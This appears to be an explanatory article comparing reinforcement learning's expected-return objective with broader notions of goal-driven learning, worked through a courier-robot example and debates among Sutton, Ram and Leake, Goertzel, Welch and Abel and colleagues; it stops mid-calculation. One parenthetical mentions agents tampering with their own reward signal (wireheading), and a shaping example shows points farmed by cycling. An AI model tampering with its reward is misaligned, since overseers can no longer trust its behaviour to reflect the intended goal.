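# Reinforcement learning and goal-driven learning: how maximising expected reward differs from pursuing goals in general

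## What does a reinforcement learner maximise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number it receives after each step. In supervised learning, which is more common, a system learns to give correct answers to new inputs from examples that pair each input with the correct answer. A reinforcement learner gets only the reward, sometimes long after the action that earned it, and has to learn over many attempts which actions increase it. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and to fine-tune language models.

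Goal-driven learning is a wider and looser idea than reinforcement learning. It includes any learning that is directed by goals or evaluated against them, whether or not anyone has written those goals down as rewards. How much wider it is depends on the meaning of "as much reward as it can", which has a precise mathematical form.

### Agents, environments and Markov decision processes

Researchers split every reinforcement learning problem into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. In a robot that delivers parcels, the agent is the program that picks the routes. The environment includes the streets and the customers, but also the robot's wheels and battery, because the program can only influence them through its commands.

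The two interact in a loop. The agent observes the situation and takes an action, the situation changes, and the agent receives a reward along with its next observation. The state is a description of the situation detailed enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next. For the courier, it might consist of the robot's location, the parcels on board and the battery charge. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far.

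A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of this loop. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a rule that assigns rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A reward is also called Markov if it depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state.

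Real agents often observe only part of the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of the field, gives the example of an agent in a maze that may see the same view of a door in many places. The right action can then depend on where the agent has been, so a good policy needs some memory. The simplest fix is to treat the last few observations together as the state.

In the usual formalism, the reward comes from the environment. In Murphy's diagram of a general agent, the agent calculates the reward itself by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. The mathematics of maximisation is much the same either way, and in engineering practice a person has usually chosen the rule that determines the reward.

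### Expected, future, reward

The learner's task is to find the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ is the reward after the action following that, and so on. The sum inside the brackets is the return. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The whole expression is called the expected discounted return.

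Reward is a single number, so the designer has to put everything the courier robot should take into account on one scale. If parcels and scratched paintwork both matter, someone must decide how many parcels a scratch is worth. To keep the example simple, we assume the robot earns one unit of reward for each parcel it delivers and nothing else affects its reward.

"Expected" needs an example. The robot can take route A, which delivers 5 parcels for certain, or route B, which delivers 12 parcels with probability one half and none otherwise (perhaps a bridge on the way is closed half the time). The expected returns are:

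- Route A: 1 × 5 = 5
- Route B: ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6

A robot that maximises expected return takes route B, which averages 6 parcels a day but never delivers exactly 6 on any single day. Over a hundred days, route B delivers about 600 parcels, against 500 for route A, but on about half of those days it delivers none. The robot still chooses route B because expected return depends only on the average.

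The remaining word, "future", means that the sum covers all later rewards and not just the next one. An action that brings no immediate reward can still be the best one if it leads to enough reward later. The discount factor, γ, determines how much later rewards count. Suppose that route B is longer, so its parcels arrive two steps later than route A's, and that γ is 0.9. Route B is then worth 0.9² × 6 = 4.86, which is less than 5, so the robot should take route A. With γ at 0.99, route B is worth about 5.88 and is again the better choice. The better route changes at a discount factor of roughly 0.913. Two engineers who agree on the reward for every parcel can therefore set the robot different tasks by choosing different discount factors.

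Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. The technical one is that without it, a sum of rewards that runs forever may be infinite, and then comparing policies by their totals makes no sense. A reward of 1 at every step adds up without limit, but with a discount factor γ of 0.9 the total is 10. The other reason is that discounting favours reaching rewards sooner. With γ at 0.99, an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps gets a discounted return of 0.86, while one that needs 17 steps gets 0.84. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

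The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues after each step. A factor of 0.95 then gives an average lifetime of about 20 steps, or two seconds for a machine that acts ten times a second. That is short for a courier robot, though it may suit a controller that keeps the robot upright.

Discounting is optional. If a task stops after a known number of steps, the designer can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards. For tasks with no natural end, some researchers use the average reward per step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) covers all these versions with a single formula, in which the discount factor can vary between steps and can drop to zero where an episode ends.

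### Why the Markov assumption helps

To choose well, an agent needs some estimate of what will follow, which a value function provides. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state onwards if the agent follows that policy. A state's value can differ from its immediate reward. A delivery robot earns no reward at a charging station because it delivers no parcels there, but when its battery is nearly empty, the station may be the most valuable place for it to be.

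Assigning values to actions is often more useful. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows some policy from then on. If that policy is the best available, the agent can choose well by taking the action with the highest value in its current state.

These values would be hopeless to compute if each one required a look at every possible future. They do not, because the return has a convenient structure. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. When the rewards and the transitions are both Markov, the expected return from the next step on depends only on the next state. So the best achievable action values satisfy

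Q(s, a) = expected next reward + γ × expected value of the best action in the next state

This is a form of Bellman's equation, which replaces one very large calculation with many small ones. A courier that chooses among 4 streets 20 times in a row has 4²⁰ possible sequences of choices, about 1.1 trillion. If the town has 500 distinct states, a table of action values has only 2,000 entries, and the equation links each entry to those one step ahead.

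A reward that depends on the history breaks this link. Suppose the courier earns a bonus at the end of the day only if it delivered the parcels in the order it collected them. Its location and remaining load don't show whether it has kept to the order, so of two robots in the same state, one may still be able to earn the bonus while the other cannot. Here the problem is easy to fix by adding to the state a record of whether the order has held so far.

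In principle, adding information to the state always works, since a state can contain the entire history, but such states take up more memory as the history grows and may never occur twice. Sometimes nobody knows what information to add. Murphy's example is an agent in the video game *Minecraft* whose task is to shear a sheep. A single frame may not show whether the agent has succeeded, so the developers of MineDojo, a training system, built a reward model that scores a sequence of recent frames against a written description of the task.

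### Q-learning

If the designer knows all the transition probabilities and rewards, and the problem is small enough, a computer can solve Bellman's equation directly. Usually the designer does not know them, and the agent has to learn from what happens when it acts. Q-learning is one of the best-known methods for doing this. It starts with a guess for every action value and corrects one guess after each step:

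new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a) ]

The expression in square brackets is an error, the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward r that the agent has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it has reached. The step size α (alpha) sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. It is normally small because a single outcome may be due to luck.

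Suppose the courier's routes are now one leg of a longer day. The current estimate for route B is 4, the step size is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot takes route B, finds the bridge open and delivers 12 parcels. It ends up across town, in a state where the best action has an estimated value of 2. The fresh estimate is 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8, so the error is 13.8 − 4 = 9.8. The new value for route B is 4 + 0.1 × 9.8 = 4.98.

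If the bridge is closed on the next trip, the fresh estimate is only 1.8, and the value falls back from 4.98 to about 4.66. If the estimate for the far side of town stays at 2, the value of route B drifts over many trips towards 6 + 1.8 = 7.8 and then hovers around it. The robot never needs the probability that the bridge is open, because the repeated corrections produce the average.

This only works if the robot keeps trying route B. In the simple choice between the two routes, suppose both estimates start at zero and the robot always takes the route with the higher estimate. If it tries route A first, the estimate for A rises above zero, and it never tries B. It delivers 5 parcels a day when it could have averaged 6. A common remedy is to pick an action at random some small fraction of the time, say one step in ten, and to follow the estimates otherwise. The random steps reduce reward when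 they go to actions already known to be poor, and how to balance exploration against the use of what the agent has learned is a large research topic.

### Problem, algorithm and policy

The robot stuck on route A shows why "what does a reinforcement learner maximise?" can get more than one answer. "Reinforcement learning" refers to both a problem and the methods for tackling it, and people readily extend the term to the systems those methods produce.

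The problem is to find a policy with the highest expected return. In the courier's case, the solution is route B, whether or not anyone ever builds the robot.

A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for such a policy. Q-learning estimates action values. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in whatever direction seems to increase the expected return. Model-based methods first learn how the environment behaves and then use that to plan. None of these methods is guaranteed to succeed in general. Q-learning converges on the best action values if it stores them in a table, explores enough and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate. Murphy notes that it may diverge when a neural network or some other approximation replaces the table, and that policy-gradient methods provably converge for many common kinds of policy, but only to a local optimum. A local optimum is a policy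 that no small change improves, though a very different policy might be better.

When learning stops, the trained policy remains. It may be a table of numbers, or a neural network that turns camera images into steering commands. An engineer can then disconnect the reward signal, and the robot will keep taking the route it learned. Saying that the policy "maximises reward" is now a claim about how well its behaviour scores. The claim may be true, nearly true or false, and it was false for the robot that never tried route B. Whether the policy has goals of its own is a separate question.

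### The reward hypothesis and the word "goal"

So far, expected return could be just a convenient target for tasks such as parcel delivery and board games. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the far more ambitious reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising an expected sum of rewards, where the reward is one number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues cite Sutton's original statement, a 2017 version by Michael Littman and the 2018 edition of the field's standard textbook, which Sutton co-wrote. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three assumptions that have shaped the field.

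Bowling and colleagues also explain why the reward hypothesis matters. John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If this definition and the reward hypothesis are both right, fully solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. The later "reward is enough" hypothesis of Silver and colleagues (2021) is a related but separate claim that intelligence and its various abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Sutton's reward hypothesis is about goals, and whether it is true depends on what one counts as a goal.

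Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* that the textbook uses "goal" in two ways. In its formal passages, the agent's goal is to maximise return, while in its informal ones, goals are ordinary accomplishments such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. A person making breakfast pursues a series of these, each in the service of another. The reward hypothesis could connect the two uses. If it holds for people, Ady and colleagues write, then evolution has shaped our bodies' reward signals to steer us towards things like spoons and refrigerators, though it is not obvious on what basis the body generates those signals.

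The two uses of "goal" still differ. The courier robot's goal in the formal sense is the highest possible expected return, and no delivery completes it. Getting to the harbour before noon is a goal in the everyday sense, and by noon the robot has either achieved it or failed.

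## What is goal-driven learning, and why is it called more general?

There are two ways the courier robot can have the goal of reaching the harbour before noon. An engineer might judge each day's run a success or failure by whether the robot arrives in time, even though nothing inside the robot represents the harbour or noon. Or the robot might store a description of that outcome and use it to choose a route, notice that it doesn't know the way, and decide what to learn.

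The phrase "goal-driven learning" is easy to misread because "goal" can mean either an objective or a representation. If a goal is an objective, it is any standard that ranks or sorts policies or histories. Maximising expected return is then one goal among many, so goal-driven learning looks like the more general idea. If a goal is a representation, goal-driven learning is a process in which something inside the learner stands for a wanted outcome and directs what the learner does or learns. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, a book that discusses the reasoning system NARS, similarly uses "goal" in two senses. Informally, the word means a stable state or direction of development in a system. In technical passages, it means a statement that the system tries to realise, which is a special case of the informal meaning.

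### How an explicit goal can direct learning

The main account of goals as representations comes from the computer scientists Ashwin Ram and David Leake, who drew together work from artificial intelligence, psychology and education in the mid-1990s. They start from the fact that no learner has time to draw every inference or store every fact, and that some true knowledge is of no use to the learner. In *A Framework for Goal-Driven Learning*, they conclude that a learner should work out what information its goals require and let that guide its learning.

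In his preface to Ram and Leake's book *Goal-Driven Learning*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell describes a chess player who has just lost their queen and wants to know what kind of position leads to that. A method that only looks for regularities across examples would need hundreds or thousands of positions to learn which features of the board matter. People usually need only a handful, because they can explain the loss. In this case, the opposing knight was attacking the king and queen at once, and the three pawns in the second row were irrelevant.

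Ram and Leake give the example of a first-time stereo buyer in New York who has $500 and knows nothing about stereos. The buyer's task goal is to get good value for the money. While planning the purchase, the buyer keeps a "reasoning trace", a record of subgoals, decisions, the reasons for them and attempts to recall information. The plan soon stalls because the buyer doesn't know enough to choose a shop or a stereo.

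Ram and Leake call this a reasoning failure, using "failure" broadly to include dead ends, surprises, unexpected successes and problems that the learner only anticipates. The learner then goes through the trace to find the source of the failure, because different sources require different kinds of learning. A buyer who never knew which brands are good needs new information, while one who knew but didn't remember in the shop needs to reorganise their memory.

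This analysis produces a learning goal, which specifies both what to learn and why. The buyer's might be "find out which shops are good, in order to decide where to buy the stereo". Including the reason lets the buyer set the learning goal aside and return to it when an opportunity arises, such as meeting an expert on sound equipment at a party.

Once the learner has decided what to learn, it has to decide how and when. It arranges its learning goals in a network that records their priorities and dependencies. For example, the buyer has to learn what makes a good stereo shop before comparing particular shops. The learner then selects the goals to pursue now and chooses a strategy for each. The buyer could ask friends, read magazine reviews or generalise from demonstrations. A buyer who can judge what is inside the equipment could also take it apart.

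Q-learning has no such stages. After each trip, the courier robot corrects the value of the action it has just taken, whether or not that correction will ever be useful. A courier that was goal-driven in Ram and Leake's sense would notice that it couldn't choose well, trace the difficulty to not knowing whether the bridge was open, and perhaps look for a timetable of closures.

One might object that Q-learning has a goal too, namely to correct its estimates. Ram and Leake take up a version of this worry from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. Any system that runs a built-in procedure has, in some sense, the "goal" of running it, and then every learner is trivially goal-driven. They avoid this by counting something as a goal only if the learner represents it explicitly and can plan for it, make decisions about it and even suspend or drop it. The goal need not be conscious. Fixed biases and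 constraints may influence learning, but they don't meet the condition. (Ram and Leake call these "policies", a use of the word unrelated to policies in reinforcement learning.)

They don't expect all learning to be goal-driven either. A completely goal-driven reasoner would notice only what it was already looking for, so some of a reasoner's processing has to run without goals.

Ram and Leake present the framework as a way to organise research and acknowledge that no single study had investigated it as a whole, but they have support for some of its parts. For example, in a chapter of Ram and Leake's book, Evelyn Ng and Carl Bereiter report that students who built their own learning agendas learned more effectively than students who were just trying to complete the assigned tasks.

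Explicit goals and expected values can go together. In another chapter, Marie desJardins describes a system that decides what to learn next by calculating the expected utility of learning particular things. Utility is a number for how useful the learning would be to the system's tasks. The system is therefore goal-driven in Ram and Leake's sense, although it chooses by an expected value much as a reinforcement learner does.

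### Goertzel's case for goals beyond reward

In a 2009 blog post, "Reinforcement Learning: Some Limitations of the Paradigm", the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued for a wider notion of goal. His criticism mainly concerned goals as objectives. He defined reward-seeking as planning a course of action that should lead to a future "that, in the future, you will consider to be good". Tyler (2009) quotes this definition at the start of *Ben G on reinforcement-learning and the wirehead problem*, a newsgroup discussion of the post.

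The definition depends on when the judging happens. A reward-seeker plans for whatever it will rate highly once it gets there, but a planner can also go by the standards it holds now. The two come apart when an action would change the standards. Suppose someone could take a job that would gradually make them content to neglect their friends. The resulting life is good by their later standards and bad by their present ones. If they turn the job down for that reason, they are pursuing a goal without seeking reward in Goertzel's sense. Planning for one's own future approval is then just one of the things a goal-seeker might do. (Goertzel's own thought experiment involves a button that gives its user extreme pleasure, which raises the further problem of agents that tamper with their reward.)

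However, reinforcement learning is usually defined differently. Expected return is a sum of numbers and does not depend on what the agent will approve of later. An agent could also score imagined futures with its current reward rule, and so maximise reward by present standards. Tim Tyler, who started the newsgroup discussion, objected that Goertzel had given no references for his definition. Tyler preferred to define reinforcement learning systems as those that learn from one or more numerical reward signals. Under that definition, a system could end up with a goal in the outside world, such as collecting gold, and the sharp contrast between reward-seeking and goal-seeking disappears.

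Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, gives a mathematical version of the wider idea. He builds on a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who score an agent by its expected total reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Their reward comes from the environment. Goertzel separates the goal from the environment and defines a goal as a function that takes a stretch of history and returns a reward. The agent receives its current goal along with its observations, and that goal determines the reward at each step.

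If the agent has the same goal from time t₁ to time t₂, its expected goal-achievement is

V = E[ sum of the rewards from t₁ to t₂ ]

There is no discount factor here, because the interval has an end.

This definition allows several things that a fixed Markov reward does not. Because the goal function can depend on the history, the bonus for delivering parcels in the order of collection needs no extra record in the robot's state. Each goal also comes with its own time-scales, the lengths of time over which it makes sense to judge performance. Ten minutes is too short for "reach the harbour before noon", while a morning is about right. The goal can also change. The robot might have the harbour goal in the morning and the delivery-order goal in the afternoon, and a single policy can serve both because it takes the current goal as an input.

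To rate an agent overall, Goertzel takes a weighted sum over environments, goals and suitable time-scales:

score = sum of (weight of environment) × (weight of goal in that environment) × V

Suppose the courier robot works in one town and has only those two goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for success. The harbour goal has a weight of 0.7, and the robot achieves it with probability 0.8. The delivery-order goal has a weight of 0.3, and the robot achieves it with probability 0.5. The robot's score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

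Goals still produce numbers, and the expected sum of those numbers measures how well the agent does. An engineer could convert this arrangement back into a Markov reward by putting the history, the time and the current goal into the state. Goertzel's definition of expected goal-achievement is therefore more general than a single fixed Markov reward, but not more general than expected reward as such.

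Later in the same paper, Goertzel imagines agents with several goal functions that "need not be expressible as expected reward functions" and can be any mappings from future histories to real numbers. Such an agent would search through every program up to some length and running time, which is impossible in practice, and keep the Pareto-optimal ones. A program is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another.

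Suppose the courier's route A delivers 5 parcels with no scratches, route B averages 6 parcels with one scratch, and a new route C delivers 4 parcels with one scratch. Route C is eliminated because A is better on both counts. Routes A and B both remain, and this comparison doesn't require deciding how many parcels a scratch is worth.

### Welch's case that every goal is a reward

But the robot can only take one route. Curt Welch, who calls himself a reinforcement learning advocate, made a similar argument in the discussion Tyler had started. Suppose an agent has two reward signals. Moving its arm up gives +1 on one signal and −1 on the other, and doing anything else gives the reverse. The agent has to do something with its arm, and Welch argued that it can't decide what to do until some formula sets how much one reward is worth relative to the other, reducing the two signals to a single number.

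Welch (2009), in *A Response to Ben Goertzel's blog post on Reinforcement Learning*, claims more broadly that maximising future reward is "the most general way" to state a goal or build one into a machine. He sees people as reward-seeking machines, not goal-seeking ones, and says he has never come across a human goal he couldn't translate into reward maximisation.

One objection is that people often turn down rewards. Welch replies that this misunderstands how reinforcement learning works. Reward strengthens the behaviour that came before it, so what a person or animal does now depends on past rewards.

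Welch's example is a well-trained dog. Its owner puts a big pile of treats to one side, tells the dog to stay, and then signals it to roll over. According to Welch, the dog rolls over, although a hundred treats would be worth far more to it than the usual reward for the trick. The dog has never seen such a pile before, but it has often experienced what happens when it disobeys. Welch writes that the dog is a reinforcement learner but "not a rational pleasure seeker".

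In the newsgroup discussion, Welch applied this directly to goals. A system learns to treat things as good because they led to reward in the past. Welch calls these things secondary reinforcers and thinks they are what people mean when they talk about the system's goals. He still took a broad view of reinforcement learning two years later. When Tyler (2011) quoted a paper on "value-learners", agents that learn a utility function from experience, Welch complained that the whole paper was about reinforcement learning machines but never used the term.

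The two claims here need different support. One is that any goal can be expressed as a reward. The argument about the arm doesn't establish this, because choosing one action requires a rule for choosing, which need not involve an exchange rate. For example, the courier could rule out every route with an avoidable scratch and only then compare parcels. Tyler answered that animals have several reward signals and never combine them all centrally, since some produce action through spinal reflexes that don't involve the brain. One could still number the courier's routes afterwards in order of preference, but the numbers would only record the ordering the rule had produced. Showing that an expected sum of rewards can always reproduce such an ordering would require a mathematical proof, which Welch doesn't offer.

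Welch also claims that past rewards produce the behaviour we describe as goal-directed. The dog is a good illustration of how this could happen, although Welch presents it as a thought experiment and did not test it. But the dog leaves the larger reward uneaten, so it does not illustrate maximisation well. The training process Welch describes pushes behaviour towards reward, but the resulting behaviour may not maximise anything. His example also doesn't settle whether the trained dog has a represented goal, such as pleasing its owner, or only a strong habit.

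### Two notations for the same goal

In 2014, Matthias Rolf and Minoru Asada showed that one can also translate in the other direction, rewriting a reward problem as a problem of reaching goals. In a very simple example, the courier's goal is to deliver 12 parcels, the most it can manage in a day. If we ignore scratches, route A always leaves it 7 parcels short, while route B leaves it either 0 or 12 short with equal probability, an average of 6. A robot that minimises its average distance from the goal therefore takes route B, as the reward-maximising robot did.

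The best route depends on how distance from the goal is measured. If the goal is to deliver at least 5 parcels today, and a near miss counts as a miss, route A succeeds every day and route B only half the time, so the robot should take route A. Both tasks are about reaching goals, but only the version with average distance is a translation of the original reward problem.

Under its assumptions, a translation of this kind proves that two descriptions favour the same behaviour. If goals can be rewritten as rewards and rewards as goals, neither notation is more general for the problems that both translations cover. This doesn't mean that the robot contains anything that stands for "12 parcels", or that the two versions are equally easy to learn from.

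Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, separate these issues using a distinction from linguistics. Two sentences can differ in form but have the same meaning, and so can two goals. Abel and Ho suggest that in reinforcement learning, the reward function is the form of a goal, and the goal's meaning is the preference over policies that the rewards lead to. A single reward value, such as 7, has no meaning by itself. If an engineer triples the courier's daily totals and adds 2, routes A and B score 17 and 20 instead of 5 and 6, and the robot still prefers B.

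Goals that mean much the same can still differ in how useful they are. Abel and Ho compare eating out less with cooking at home more. The second is probably easier to plan for, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of the many places to avoid. Markov rewards are similarly useful because they allow the step-by-step calculations of Bellman's equation. A goal's form can also affect learning. Some methods estimate the full distribution of possible returns rather than only the average. Averaging that distribution gives the same preferences, but the extra detail can help a learner generalise.

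Goals are also easier to combine in some forms than in others. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows the best path for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another for the same big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the two paths, it might head straight for the big cheese and fail to collect all three. It should combine the goals first and then plan a path. Formal logic makes such combinations easy because it includes "and", "or" and "not". Abel and Ho also cite work that allows the same operations on ordinary rewards, under a few assumptions.

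Adding rewards for progress towards a goal can accidentally change which behaviour is best. Suppose a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours adds a small reward for every improvement on the previous day's time. If a five-minute improvement earns 5 points and getting slower loses none, the runner can collect points forever by slowing down and speeding up again. Deducting as many points for getting slower as the same improvement earns fixes this, because a full cycle then earns nothing. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they take the form of a difference between the values assigned to successive states.

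Abel and Ho offer their distinction as a way to frame research. They suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference, but they haven't proved it. They also think of goals as cognitive states that combine with knowledge, so they mean the distinction to be about more than notation. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury will start to stretch after learning that regular stretching helps. The runner's preference over outcomes hasn't changed, and the new behaviour comes from combining the goal with a new fact.

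### More general in what respect?

When a goal means an objective, or a standard for ranking policies, goals include expected return by definition, since it is one such standard. Goertzel and Welch disagree about whether any goals cannot be expressed as rewards. The answer depends on what counts as a reward. A fixed Markov reward over the courier's location and remaining load leaves out the delivery-order bonus, while a reward that can depend on the whole history includes it.

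Ram and Leake's goal-driven learning is not more general in this way, because it requires more of the learner than reinforcement learning does, including explicit goals, a record of its own reasoning and a choice of learning strategies. The Q-learning courier has none of these, so it is not a special case of their framework. A learner with them may be more flexible, since it can ask about the bridge instead of crossing town fifty times to find out. Whether it learns faster or better has to be tested on actual systems, since translating between goals and rewards can't settle that question.

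## Which goals can an expected sum of rewards express?

A goal is always easy to express as a reward if it is just one deterministic policy, meaning a policy that picks one action in each state. Suppose an engineer already knows what the courier robot should do in every state. The engineer can give it a reward of +1 for the right action and −1 for any other, and the right policy then earns the highest possible return. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use this construction to show that the reward hypothesis is true if a goal is defined this way.

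However, a reward like this simply specifies the correct actions in advance. Bowling and colleagues object that if a goal is just a policy, an intelligent agent has nothing left to do except carry it out. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) add a practical argument: learners in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones they do find. For example, a good reward should rank a courier that is slightly late above one that drives into the harbour.

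So the question only has content when a goal ranks many policies, or sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

### A goal that no Markov reward can express

Suppose the courier robot alternates between a north depot and a south depot. At each depot it can load from bay a or bay b, and its choice doesn't affect where it goes next. The owner wants it to use different bays at the two depots but doesn't mind which bay it uses at which depot. There are four deterministic policies, aa, ab, ba and bb, where the first letter is the bay used at the north depot and the second is the bay used at the south depot. Only ab and ba are acceptable.

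A Markov reward can depend on the depot and the bay. Let N(a) be the total discounted reward the robot collects at the north depot if it always uses bay a there, and define N(b), S(a) and S(b) in the same way. The value of each policy, starting from the north depot, is one term for the north plus one for the south:

- V(ab) = N(a) + S(b)
- V(ba) = N(b) + S(a)
- V(aa) = N(a) + S(a)
- V(bb) = N(b) + S(b)

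The values of the two acceptable policies add up to N(a) + N(b) + S(a) + S(b), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy had a higher value than each unacceptable one, the first total would be larger. The totals are equal, so no Markov reward can express this goal, whatever the discount factor.

If the owner gives a reward of 1 for bay a in the north and 1 for bay b in the south, ab earns the most. But ba then earns nothing, less than either policy the owner wanted to rule out.

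Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give this example in abstract form. They consider three ways to state a goal: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of histories of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes a goal that, in some environment, no Markov reward can express. Some goals remain inexpressible even if the designer can also choose the discount factor. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If its state is only its position, no Markov reward ranks the four constant-direction policies above all others.

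Abel and Ho's informal restatement of the theorem is stronger than the original, because it implies that every finite environment has an inexpressible goal of this kind. That is not true of an environment with a single state, for example, where the designer can express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for every acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

Whether a reward can express a goal also depends on how strictly the two must match. Suppose the owner only wants to rule out bb. If the other three policies only have to beat bb, a reward of 1 for using bay a at either depot is enough. No reward can also give those three policies exactly the same value, because V(aa) = V(ba) implies N(a) = N(b) and V(aa) = V(ab) implies S(a) = S(b), which makes bb just as good.

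To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues generated small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether some Markov reward expressed them. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are probably not much like the goals people have, so these results don't show how often a real designer's goal would be inexpressible. The check is still useful because it produces a suitable reward whenever one exists, and it runs in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem.

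### Adding the previous action to the state

In the depot example, if the state includes the bay the robot used last, the owner can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot uses a different one. Then ab and ba receive 1 at every step after the first, while aa and bb receive nothing. The proof therefore rules out only rewards that ignore the previous action.

This takes only five states here, one for each combination of the two depots and two possible previous bays, plus one for the start. Longer memories need more states. If a courier in a town with 500 states has to remember its last 10 choices among 4 streets, it may need 500 × 4¹⁰ states, or about 524 million, and a learner that keeps a table has to estimate values for each of them.

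The larger state also makes new policies possible. The robot could now use each bay twice in a row before switching, which it couldn't do when it knew only which depot it was at. The owner never said how good this policy would be, but the new reward gives it about half the full score, which may not match the owner's view.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Some goals can't be expressed as an expected sum of rewards, however much information the state includes. To identify them, it helps to start from preferences instead of numbers, as the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern did in the 1940s. They studied preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Here an outcome is a whole history, such as one day of the courier's work, so route B is a lottery between a day with 12 parcels and a day with none.

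Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, you prefer one of them or are indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if you like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, you like X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% is the same in both cases (and likewise for any other percentage).
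- Continuity: if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. The proof constructs these numbers from break-even points. Suppose a day with 12 parcels has a utility of 1 and a day with none has a utility of 0. If the owner is indifferent between 5 parcels for certain and a 60% chance of 12, then 5 parcels have a utility of 0.6. The owner therefore prefers route A, with an expected utility of 0.6, to route B, with only 0.5. This cautious preference is consistent with all four axioms, even though route B delivers more parcels on average.

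Bowling and colleagues turn utilities into rewards by setting the reward after each step equal to the change in the utility of the agent's history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so without discounting, the expected return is the expected utility. The four axioms are therefore enough for the reward hypothesis if the reward may depend on everything that has happened. For our cautious owner, the first five parcels bring a total reward of 0.6 and the next seven only 0.4, so the reward for a parcel depends on how many came before it. In general, such a reward may need a complete memory of the past, which no limited agent or observer has.

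### What a Markov reward adds

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same step comes before either of two futures, X and Y. The axiom allows this step to weaken the preference between X and Y by some factor, but not to change it in any other way. In terms of utilities,

u(step, then X) − u(step, then Y) = γ(step) × [ u(X) − u(Y) ]

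where γ(step) is between 0 and 1 and can differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom using only lotteries, with no utilities in it. When γ is 1, it has a simple reading: if X and Y are equally likely, you don't care which of them has the extra step put in front of it.

Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with γ as its discount factor, reproduces them. The depot goal violates the fifth axiom. If the robot used bay a in the north, it should prefer bay b in the south, and if it used bay b in the north, it should prefer bay a in the south. Discounting can't produce this reversal, because multiplying a preference by a factor between 0 and 1 can eliminate it but can't reverse it.

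Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier proved two closely related results. Their "memorylessness" axiom requires that your preferences about the future don't depend on how you reached the present state. Together with the four axioms above, it implies that every step has a reward and a multiplier for everything that comes later, and the multiplier can be greater than 1. To get the undiscounted sum, where the multiplier is always 1, they need a stronger axiom called additivity. They admit that additivity is hard to interpret, but one consequence is that you can improve each part of a history separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed.

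They justify memorylessness by arguing that if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything relevant to judging it. This seems reasonable for some goals, but rationality doesn't require it in the way that it requires transitivity. An owner can rationally want parcels delivered in the order they were collected, even if the robot's state doesn't include that order.

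### A limit on the chance of a bad day

Now suppose the owner wants the highest expected number of parcels delivered, provided the chance of delivering fewer than five is at most 10%. Any policy that breaks this limit ranks below every policy that meets it.

Route A delivers 5 parcels for certain, so it meets the limit. Route B delivers nothing half the time, so it doesn't, and the owner prefers A to B. But the robot could also draw lots each morning, taking route B with probability 0.2 and route A otherwise. This gives:

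- Chance of fewer than five parcels: 0.2 × ½ = 0.1
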